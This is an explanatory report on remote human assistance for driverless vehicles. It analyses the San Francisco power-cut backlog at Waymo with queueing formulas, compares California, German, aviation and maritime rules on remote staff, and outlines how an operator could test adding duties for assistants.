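In the shuttle experiment by Schrank and colleagues, trained people resolved requests while doing a memory task. The researchers deliberately chose routine requests, reasonably assuming that operators need to master the basics before they can deal with anything harder. They don't claim the results show that remote assistants can take on extra duties, though an employer might argue this.

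By the last set of trials, each participant was resolving the same three requests for the fourth time, counting the guided practice. The table compares their situation with ordinary service.

| | In the experiment | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of problem | Three, all routine | No fixed limit |
| Earlier experience of the problem | Minutes before | Possibly years before, or none |
| Action proposed on the screen | Always suitable | Sometimes wrong |
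| Arrival of the request | 25 seconds after the digits began | At any time |
| Other work | Digits unrelated to the vehicle | Calls that may concern the same problem |
| Length | About two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires | A full shift, day after day |
| Cost of a mistake | None | Possible injury |

Some of these differences favour working operators. They should find the controls easier to use after months of experience than participants did after a few minutes of training, and real consequences may make them more careful. The experiment could therefore overestimate how much a second task slows routine requests.

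The range of problems and the proposed action matter most for unfamiliar requests. In the experiment, participants could learn which of three responses each scene required, and the screen suggested the right one, so they could stay at the rule level throughout. In the cracked-road example, both the memory of earlier puddles and the suggestion on the screen would lead the operator towards the wrong answer. The operator would need attention to resist them, and a second duty would leave less of it.

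A trial in live service would include more variety, but it could easily miss the cases that matter. Suppose that one request in 500 is unlike anything the operator has met. An operator who handles 100 requests a shift would face such a case about once a week. In a trial of 300 requests, the chance of meeting none is

(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

The trial would then more likely than not contain only familiar problems. Even if an unfamiliar one occurred, it might not stand out in the records, because an operator who mistook it for a routine request would probably have answered at the usual speed.

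## What happens when many machines need help at once?

A trial of 300 requests could also miss a day when hundreds of vehicles meet the same unusual problem at the same time. Such a day occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars sent questions to remote assistants faster than the assistants could answer, and some cars stopped at junctions while they waited for answers.

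### The San Francisco power cut

A Waymo car treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company adopted these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they worked in smaller outages.

The table combines times from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the power company's account in Smart Cities Dive.

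| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cut begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused it and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The power cut peaks, city dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline, and Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
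| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

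Traffic jams and other drivers caused some of the 1,593 stops, so the figure is not a count of unanswered questions. Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other cars blocked fire crews and public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, an average of five minutes each, but one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

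SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

The backlog of requests cannot explain everything that went wrong. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, but a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling well before the surge at 5 p.m. Suspending the service did not end the problem quickly, because cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to reach a parking place or a depot, probably through some of the same dark junctions.

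### Enough assistants on average?

Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles for 17 February 2026, but these figures do not show how many of the vehicles are in service at once. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) calls that number unclear, and at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors a ratio of operators to vehicles.

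The fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles by October, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). With 70 agents on duty, there would now be 57 vehicles per agent, up from 43 in February. To keep February's ratio, Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty for 4,000 vehicles and 467 for 20,000. It may need fewer if, as it says, better software has reduced the number of requests per mile.

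A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of agents was not the only problem in December. If 70 agents were on duty, all 7,000 crossings took place in the five hours before Waymo suspended its service, and every crossing produced a question, the agents would have received about 23 questions a minute. They could have answered 140 a minute at 30 seconds each, but only 26 at 161 seconds each, the average for interventions in off-road driving, which would have left almost no time for the rest of the fleet.

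A simple confirmation should take much closer to 30 seconds than to 161. The questions must therefore have arrived very close together, taken unusually long to answer or gone to only some of the agents. Waymo described a "concentrated spike", which supports the first explanation. But Waymo also told Senator Markey in a letter that a request goes only to an available agent with the right certification, so some of the 70 agents may have been unable to help.

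Cars also normally resolve most of their questions before an agent answers, but they waited for an answer at traffic signals that were out. A forecast based on ordinary days would therefore have underestimated the work these questions would create.

### Independent and correlated requests

Requests are independent if one car's need for help does not make another's more likely. A puddle in one street and a parked van in another usually produce independent requests. Requests are correlated if they tend to arrive at the same time, often because they share a cause, such as a power cut, a flood or a software fault.

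Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. On average, about 30 cars need help, and if the requests are independent, the chance that more than 70 need it at once is less than one in a billion. Now suppose a power cut raises the chance to 50% for 829 of the cars. The expected number needing help rises to about 436. Years of ordinary service could pass without such a surge, so a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that an operation can handle one.

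### How waiting grows as staff get busier

Even independent requests sometimes arrive close together, so some have to wait. For a single assistant, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before work on a request starts:

wait = s × u/(1 − u),

where s is the average handling time and u is utilisation. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that handling times vary widely. The wait rises steeply near 100% because it depends on how much spare time is left. An assistant who goes from 90% busy to 95% has half as much spare time, and requests wait about twice as long.

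For c assistants who share one queue, the formula becomes

wait = P × s/(c × (1 − u)),

where P is the probability that all of them are busy when a request arrives. With one assistant, P equals u, which gives the first formula. For a larger pool, planners calculate P with a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917. The table shows average waits for requests that take 30 seconds each.

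| Utilisation | One assistant | 70 assistants sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | Almost none |
| 70% | 70 s | Almost none |
| 90% | 4.5 min | 1.2 s |
| 95% | 9.5 min | 4.9 s |
| 99% | 49.5 min | 39 s |

The pool does much better because a request waits only if all 70 assistants are busy, and even then one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. A company with a large pool could therefore keep its staff 90% busy with almost no waiting, although people that busy may perform worse.

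A pool of assistants can have short waits but little spare capacity. If requests rise by 10%, utilisation goes from 90% to 99% and the average wait becomes about 30 times as long. A second duty that takes a tenth of every assistant's time is slightly worse, because it leaves the equivalent of 63 full-time assistants, all of whom are needed to handle the existing requests. Utilisation is then 100%, and the formula no longer gives a finite wait. If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows until the surge ends.

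### Five hundred requests in ten minutes

Suppose that 500 requests arrive in ten minutes and 70 assistants are free. If each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants can answer 1,400 in that time, so they should cope easily if the requests are spread out. If each takes 161 seconds, they can answer only about 260, which leaves about 240 cars waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the last car will get its answer about nine minutes later.

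Timing matters even when each answer is quick. If all 500 requests arrive at once and take 30 seconds each, the assistants answer 70 every half minute. After two minutes, 220 cars are still waiting, although the assistants could answer 1,400 requests over the full ten minutes.

Passengers and emergency crews also call more often during such a surge. If 14 of the 70 assistants are on the phone, the other 56 can answer only about 210 of the longer requests in ten minutes. Waymo told San Francisco's city supervisors that the surge there had delayed its answers to both cars and callers on the emergency hotline.

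Pooling agents works well for independent requests because some cars need no help while others do. Much of this advantage is lost when a single event makes many cars need help at once. Agents who normally help cars in other cities can switch to the affected city, but with 829 cars needing help, a worldwide pool of 70 agents would still have about 12 cars each. Cars elsewhere might then have to wait behind them. A larger fleet needs fewer agents per car to handle independent requests with the same short waits, but a power cut that stops a quarter of the fleet stops five times as many cars if the fleet is five times as large.

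Stopped cars can also create new requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith was speculating, and wrote part of the piece before Waymo explained the backlog, but the mechanism is plausible. If one car has boxed in three others, answering the three first won't clear the road. An assistant who sees only one car at a time might not know which to help first.

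### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo can now tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage system and given hotline staff more training.

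Removing unnecessary questions is probably the most effective of these changes. If the 500 requests in the example fell to 100, the 70 assistants could answer them all within ten minutes, even at 161 seconds each. But the cars would then make a decision that Waymo originally thought a person should sometimes check. The change also helps only with dark signals. An earthquake might produce questions about damaged roads, which the cars could not resolve as easily.

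Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's remote operations, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. Those are good reasons to finish trips already under way, but weaker reasons to start new ones after requests for help had begun to pile up.

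Waymo called the power cut a unique challenge. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said it was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials. These could show how assistants sort a backlog and how quickly a second team can join them, which ordinary shifts rarely test.

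San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency, partly because state law now requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. A company would need about 135 assistants, nearly twice as many as Waymo reported, to answer 500 requests of 161 seconds each within ten minutes. If that many were on duty every day, most would have little to do, and the company would be tempted to give them other work. They would be a useful reserve only if they could drop that work immediately.

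A shared cause can create other problems besides a backlog. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More remote assistants could not have charged those cars, so an emergency plan also needs enough people who can reach stranded cars on the street.

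### A wrong answer without a known backlog

Remote assistance can also fail when only one car needs help, as in the Austin school-bus case, where an agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 3 March 2026, doesn't describe the agent's workload, and nobody has shown that overload led to the mistake.

Overload is still worth investigating. The car passed the bus at about 7:55 in the morning, when many school buses are on the road, so several cars might have sent requests about buses at once. An agent with other requests waiting would have had a reason to hurry. But these are only possibilities, and an agent with nothing else to do could have made the same mistake because of an unclear picture or inattention.

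There is more evidence of a problem with the cars' software. Austin's school district had reported several incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The federal road safety regulator began reviewing in November 2026 whether the update had fixed the fault. The software can't fully explain the January case, however, because the car stopped and sent a sensible question.

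The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks why the car followed the agent's advice when every company had said its vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. A car can reject a path that would take it into a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it was unsure of. If agents made more mistakes while rushing through a backlog, the cars might not catch them.

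Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a vehicle, so investigators could check whether overload played a part. They would want to know how many requests were waiting, how many the agent had just handled, and how long the agent looked at the bus before answering "No".

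## What do current rules require?

Regulators can limit how many machines each person supervises, set a maximum response time, or require machines to stay safe when nobody responds. A limit on machines is easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for how often they need help. A maximum response time does, because a company whose cars need more help has to put more people on duty to meet it. Requiring machines that can wait safely removes much of the time pressure, although a waiting machine could still block an ambulance. California has debated or adopted versions of all three, and its debate shows how hard it is to turn research on supervision into law.

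### California's proposed ratio

State senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 would at first have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles at all times. A company would have faced a $5,000 penalty for each violation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The table shows the ratio at different stages in the legislature.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Minimum staffing |
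|---|---|---|
| April | Two Senate committees consider the bill | One person per three vehicles |
| 14 May | The Senate Appropriations Committee amends it | One person per five vehicles |
| 22 June | Assembly transportation committee staff recommend removing the ratio | One person per five vehicles |
| 1 July | The Assembly communications committee considers a revised bill | No ratio |
| 30 September | The governor signs the bill | No ratio |

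For every 1,000 cars in service, a company would have needed 334 people under the first ratio and 200 under the second. Waymo reported 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about 23 per 1,000. Even if only half of those vehicles were on the road at once, Waymo would have needed more than four times as many people to meet the second ratio.

Cortese's office wrote in *No Driver, No Oversight?* that it wanted to end "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". The bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, pointed to the San Francisco power cut and the emergency staff who waited on hold. Firefighters' and highway patrol associations also supported the bill. SEIU had an interest in jobs as well as safety, and argued that companies replacing human drivers should keep the new remote jobs in the United States, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation.

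Some accounts of the power cut overstated how many Waymo cars it stalled. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor* put the number at reportedly about 1,500, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis put it in the thousands. Waymo logged 1,593 stops, but only 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The number of stops shows how often cars needed help, but a ratio would have applied to the number of cars.

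The ratio would still have helped that day. With one assistant for every five of the 829 cars, Waymo would have had 166 assistants for the affected area alone. At 161 seconds per request, they could have answered about 620 requests in ten minutes, compared with about 260 for 70 assistants.

On an ordinary day, five cars that each needed one minute of help per hour would keep an assistant busy for only five minutes of each hour. Under a rule that only counts people, the company could fill the other 55 minutes with other duties. It could then meet the required ratio of assistants to cars but have no spare capacity when many cars needed help at once.

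### The evidence legislators saw

The Senate Committee on Transportation told legislators that researchers had not agreed on an ideal ratio of people to vehicles, and that studies had found values from 1:2 to 1:12. It said the ratio depends on factors including how often cars need help, how complex the requests are and whether they come in surges. It also cited an experiment by Bogg and Birrell in which people monitored best when they had five to seven cars.

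That experiment tested continuous monitoring, whereas Waymo's assistants respond to requests, as the same Senate analysis explained a page earlier. The analysis did not point out this difference, so a legislator could easily have read "five to seven" as a finding about the work Waymo's assistants do.

The Assembly committee's analysis noted that the experiment had separated monitoring from intervening, but still applied the result to remote assistants. It concluded that research suggests one assistant for every five vehicles and that "higher ratios are still safe", meaning more vehicles per person. The experiment supports neither conclusion, because it did not test people who answer requests.

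The utilisation formula helps show when these ratios would make sense for people who answer requests. If an assistant should be busy for no more than 70% of the time, they can spend 42 minutes of each hour helping vehicles. One assistant per five vehicles would then suit cars that each need 8.4 minutes of help per hour, and one per three would suit cars that each need 14 minutes. Even 8.4 minutes is 14% of each hour, and a robotaxi that needed that much help would not work very well as a driverless car. The proposed ratios are therefore hard to justify by ordinary workload, though they could be justified as a reserve for emergencies.

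The bill's opponents made a similar point. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike and was not tied to measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked legislators not to set any ratio in law until they had seen how a new rule on response times worked. Committee staff added that a ratio based on today's driverless cars would soon be out of date because the cars will improve.

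These are good objections to a fixed number, but the industry was partly responsible for the lack of a better limit. Seven companies had refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene, and legislators needed that figure to set a limit based on requests per hour. With it, the state could have limited each assistant's workload and let the number of cars per assistant rise as the software improved.

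### What the final law requires

The official summary of the final law contains no ratio. It describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, which appears to be a rule about networks.

SB 1246, now Chapter 1021 of the state's 2026 statutes, also covers staffing. When it takes effect on 1 July 2028, each company must ensure, "through its staffing and assignments", that remote drivers or assistants can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support. The bill had included a similar duty since the spring, along with the ratio that legislators later dropped.

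The word "assignments" is the closest the law comes to limiting additional tasks. An assistant who can't leave a passenger's call can't respond immediately to a stopped car, so a company might have to give passenger calls to other staff or keep enough assistants off those calls.

The law does not define "immediately", so much depends on how regulators interpret the duty. A regulator would probably accept the average wait of a second or so that a large pool can achieve on an ordinary day, but the same pool could not respond immediately to hundreds of simultaneous requests. The law makes an exception only when a wider telecommunications failure beyond the company's control cuts a car's mobile connection. A power cut that left the mobile network working would apparently not qualify.

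It is also unclear which requests the duty covers. The duty appears in a paragraph about the phone line for emergency officials, so a company could argue that it does not cover a car's routine request about traffic cones. But the same passage refers to remote assistance sessions, which supports a broader reading.

Each company works out its own maximum number of simultaneous sessions from its design, hazard analysis and capacity planning. The number can therefore reflect the cars' actual needs, as the industry wanted, but a company that underestimates a surge will set its requirement too low. After December 2025, a hazard analysis that left out a city-wide power cut would be hard to defend.

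Enforcement of the staffing duty is fairly weak. A city can sue for up to $5,000 when a company fails to send a technician to a stranded car, and for up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. Neither penalty covers a shortage of remote assistants, although the April version of the bill would have imposed $5,000 for each failure to respond immediately. Instead, a company must certify that it complies before the state will renew its permit or let it expand into new conditions. Most heavy trucks are exempt from that certification.

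Legislators also removed requirements in earlier versions of the law that companies keep data on the staffing and assignments of remote workers and report each month how often those workers had exercised control. The final law requires companies to report technicians' response times and the companies' own responses to crashes, obstructions and emergencies. The public may therefore still not learn how many cars each remote assistant covers or how often the cars request help.

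The law has a separate rule for failures that affect a whole fleet. The company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance had warned that an earlier definition of these failures could send emergency officials too many notices about minor incidents, and the final definition covers only events that disable a "substantial number" of cars in one area. The event must also arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. A traffic-light outage doesn't meet that condition, but a backlog at a shared remote-assistance centre probably does, so the rule might apply to an event like the San Francisco power cut only once a backlog had formed.

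### Thirty seconds to answer an emergency call

California legislators passed AB 1777 in 2024, more than a year before the power cut. Since 1 July 2026, the law has required companies to run a free phone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Firefighters or police standing beside a car must be able to reach a person just as quickly through a voice device in the car.

The person who answers the phone must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Taken literally, this rule would be impossible to follow, because nobody could have that awareness of thousands of cars. The legislature's background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), refers only to awareness of the vehicle concerned. Even under that narrower reading, the person may have to find the right car and study its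 video while the caller waits, after the 30 seconds have ended.

The deadline covers only how quickly a caller reaches a person. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs, but the rules set no time limit for doing so. A company could meet the deadline by answering every call in ten seconds, even if it then left dispatchers on hold.

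SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, urged the state to collect monthly figures on how many emergency calls reach a suitable person within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. It noted that the proposed regulations did not require this. Such figures would not cover what happened after someone answered.

A few people with no other duties could probably meet the deadline even on a bad day. San Francisco's dispatchers spent 156 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo during the power cut. If those calls had arrived at random over five hours, they would have kept one person busy about half the time. By Erlang's formula, a caller would then have about an 11% chance of having to wait with two people answering calls, and under 2% with three. Real calls would come closer together, and other cities and people using the cars' voice devices might call too. Still, a small separate team is probably a cheap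 way to protect emergency calls from competing work.

Until 2028, state law sets a deadline only for calls, so a company that uses the same staff for calls and cars has a reason to move assistants from cars to phones during a surge. The cars then wait longer and block more streets, which leads to more calls.

Emergency officials can also tell a company that its cars must leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. Early in a power cut, this could reduce the need for help by keeping more cars away from junctions where the traffic lights are out, though it would not free cars that had already stopped.

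### What California asks about remote staff

The California DMV, which issues permits for driverless vehicles, adopted new rules on remote staff in April 2026. The rules require a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants it needs at a given time, but they set no ratio of assistants to vehicles. A company may assign a request only to someone trained and certified to handle that type of request. The requirements cover both tests and commercial services.

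According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the section on remote staff in an earlier draft of the rules would have required manufacturers to assess and report a maximum number of vehicles. The final rules require a company to explain its method, but not to state a limit or show that it tested one.

The section on remote assistants does not limit how many requests a person may handle at once or what else they may do. It requires assistants to be able to follow instructions from emergency crews and stop a car in its path, which adds to their work when cars are most likely to need help.

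A company must describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue among its remote drivers, but the rules don't require this for assistants. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, as the Assembly's background paper explains, while remote drivers of cars have no such limit. Eleven hours is a very long time to stay vigilant, since people in laboratory tests began to miss more signals within half an hour.

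If a company has too few assistants, the DMV can now reduce its number of cars, hours or service area, where before it could only suspend the company's permit. Taking cars off the road can reduce assistants' workload much sooner than hiring and training more of them.

### Germany's requirement for a vehicle that can wait

Under German law, a person called the Technical Supervisor helps an automated vehicle only after it has brought itself to a safe stop, and the help must not be time-critical. Schrank and colleagues write that the supervisor must approve alternative manoeuvres, switch off automated driving, assess the vehicle's signals and take any safety measures needed in response, and contact passengers after an emergency stop. They describe no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor.

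If help is never urgent, a supervisor who is busy with another vehicle delays passengers but should not endanger them. This makes the German approach the most favourable to additional tasks. It also avoids having to predict exactly how many vehicles one person can handle, which researchers can't yet do for real services.

But even when a vehicle stops safely, its supervisor can still give it the wrong answer, as in the school-bus case in Austin. A German supervisor distracted by a call could make the same kind of mistake when clearing a manoeuvre, however long the vehicle can wait.

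The approach also works less well when many vehicles stop at once. Each may be stopped safely for its own passengers, but together they may block a street. A rule that treats help as non-urgent gives the operator little reason to keep extra staff available for these events.

The list of duties also conflicts slightly with the research. Schrank and colleagues recommended having someone else communicate with passengers, but the law assigns that task to the supervisor after an emergency stop. An operator could have other staff take ordinary passenger calls, but the supervisor would still be responsible for contacting passengers just when the vehicle needs attention.

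When Schrank and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, remote assistance was the only form of remote operation Germany allowed on public roads. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period. A remote driver can't have a supervisor's freedom to take on other work.

### Drones, control towers and ships

In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules allows a remote pilot to operate only one small drone at a time without a waiver. This limit applies only to the number of aircraft, so it does not determine what other work the pilot may do during a flight.

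The rule sets the strictest possible ratio by default, but an operator can get a waiver by convincing the agency that the flight will be safe. The agency has granted waivers for light shows in which one pilot launches hundreds of drones. The drones follow a prepared routine over a closed area, so the pilot has few decisions to make about any one of them. California's bill would have set a looser ratio but given companies no equivalent way to get an exception by presenting evidence.

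Waivers take time and suit unusual flights better than daily deliveries. In August 2025 the agency proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would rely on highly automated aircraft and make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, mainly responsible for safety. This would bring drone delivery closer to how robotaxi companies already work.

European guidance on air traffic control deals with simultaneous work more directly. Controllers at some small airports now watch the runway through cameras from a distant centre instead of from a tower. One controller can serve two or more airports at once, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls "multiple mode". The agency's guidance draws on trials from SESAR, a European air traffic research programme. The agency expects each provider to show through a local safety assessment that its controllers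 can handle the work.

A local assessment can account for factors that a ratio omits. Two airports with ten flights a day each may be easy to combine if their flights never coincide, but difficult if both have a landing at nine o'clock. The provider can also reschedule flights or hand one airport to a colleague, because it usually knows the traffic in advance. A robotaxi company can't schedule its cars' requests.

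Rules for ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what an operator must achieve but not how. An operator who wants one remote crew to look after several ships must therefore justify that number itself. The crew may have many minutes to respond when a ship is in open water but very few when it is entering a busy port, so a number that is safe for one part of a voyage may be too high for another.

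## How can an organisation decide whether to add a duty?

Suppose a transport operator has one remote assistant for ten automated shuttles. A call centre answers passengers' calls, and the operator wants the assistant to answer them instead. Suppose also that each shuttle sends the assistant two one-minute requests an hour, and that its passengers make one two-minute call an hour. The operator can learn a good deal about whether the change is safe before paying for a test.

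### What to ask before any test

The operator should first check which senses and decisions the two jobs share. A call needs hearing and speech, while a request needs the eyes and a hand, which favours the plan. But both need decisions, and some calls need the eyes too. A passenger who asks about a lost umbrella needs little more than a phone number, but if a passenger reports that someone has collapsed, the assistant has to look at the cabin video and think about nothing else. The operator should therefore listen to a sample of past calls and sort them by what the assistant would have had to look at and decide. If eight of the ten calls an hour are routine and two concern the shuttle or someone's safety, only the eight routine calls are good candidates for the added duty.

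The operator then needs to know whether the assistant can drop a call at once. One button could return a routine caller to the call centre, but a frightened passenger is much harder to leave. The operator can test this by sending a practice request during a call and timing how long the assistant takes to start studying the video.

Requests keep the assistant busy for an average of 20 minutes an hour, and the calls would add another 20. Utilisation would rise from 33% to 67%, just under the 70% limit that some studies suggest. If every job waited its turn, the queueing formula for a single assistant gives an average wait of about 2 minutes 40 seconds, up from 30 seconds. But if the assistant always dropped a call when a request arrived, requests would still wait only about 30 seconds. Being able to drop a call therefore matters more here than the total amount of work.

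The order in which the assistant handles tasks matters even more when many arrive at once. Suppose a burst water main stops four shuttles and a passenger in each one calls. The last shuttle waits three minutes for help if the assistant deals with the shuttles' requests first, and 11 minutes if the assistant finishes the calls first.

Finally, the operator should ask what happens if help is late. A shuttle waiting in a lay-by only delays its passengers, but one stopped on a tram line endangers them. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that companies relying on a vehicle to pull over by itself assume it can do so without a person's guidance. The operator should check this assumption along the whole route. Passengers' calls can also be urgent, and someone with chest pains can't wait while the assistant plots a path around a van.

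If the assistant can't drop the calls and late help could injure someone, the operator should reject the plan without testing it. The eight routine calls in this case are worth testing.

### Designing the test

The operator should test its own trained assistants, because most published experiments used people who had just learned the task. Each assistant should work some shifts with the calls and some without, in varying order, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement. The test should take place in a simulator of the real workstation, so that mistakes can't hurt anyone.

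Test shifts should be as long as real ones. Aurora assigns its remote staff to 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. A two-hour test in the afternoon would reveal little about how staff perform at the end of a fourth night shift. The operator should also score performance in the last hours of each shift separately.

Some failures in the test should come without warning. A shuttle might stop without sending a request, or propose an unsafe path that looks routine. The test also needs unfamiliar scenes, such as water welling up through the road, because skill on practised problems carries over only partly to new ones. Each scene works only once per person, and colleagues will talk about it, so the organisation needs a large stock of scenes.

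The assistants should also face several requests at once while passengers are calling. Colley and colleagues provide a useful model, since they sent novices up to four requests at once, but they gave the novices no other duty. In the shuttle test, co-workers could play the passengers, including some who are upset or refuse to hold. The operator should score the calls as well, because an assistant might keep supervising the shuttles well by giving passengers poor answers.

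Experts should decide the right response to each scene in advance, so that an unsafe approval counts as a failure even if the simulated shuttle happens to avoid a crash. When a treatment has no recorded harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to an extra duty.

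### Why averages mislead

Suppose that nine of the ten assistants never miss an urgent request, while the tenth misses 10% of them when calls are coming in. If all ten get the same number of urgent requests, the average failure rate is 1%, which may look acceptable even though passengers face a 10% risk of being missed when the tenth assistant is on duty and calls are coming in.

Averages can hide poor performance. An assistant may do well for 11 hours and badly in the twelfth, or handle single requests well and pairs badly. The operator should therefore look at results for each person, each part of the shift and each kind of scene, and examine the longest delay and every wrong answer individually.

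### How many trials are enough?

Even a test without any failures leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
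| 34 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty-four people took part in the shuttle experiment with the memory task. If each of them had faced one emergency and handled it correctly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 8%. To show that the rate is no higher than 1%, the operator needs about 300 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who have never had a disaster with a procedure to estimate how high the risk could be. After more than 30 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 8.8% for 34 cases and 1% for 300.

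These figures apply only if the trials are independent, but 30 trials from each of ten assistants are not, because someone who misses one emergency may be more likely to miss another. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. If r is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 300/3.9, or about 77, independent trials, and the limit rises to 3.8%. Testing more people with fewer trials each would be better, so small operators may need to run a test together.

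Rare failures also lengthen the test. With one hidden failure per shift, 299 trials with the calls and 299 without would take 598 shifts. Ten assistants who each work an average of 3.5 shifts a week would need about 17 weeks. More frequent failures would shorten the test, but would also remind assistants to watch. A reasonable compromise is to use frequent trials to test decisions about difficult scenes, and rare, hidden failures to test whether assistants notice them.

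Measuring how much harm the calls do takes even more trials. The operator would need roughly 770 independent trials in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 3%. A small operator probably can't run that many, so it may have to settle for showing that failures stay below a limit.

The right limit on the failure rate depends on the size of the fleet. If ten shuttles produce one urgent request a week, a 1% failure rate means about one failure every two years. At the same rates, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles would have about one failure a week.

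### Alerts and automation that takes over work

If assistants fail too often, the operator can change the workstation and test it again, since a change that seems helpful can make performance worse. Bogg and Birrell tested an amber border that alerted people to stopped vehicles, and it made them less likely to step in, even during stops meant to prompt them to act.

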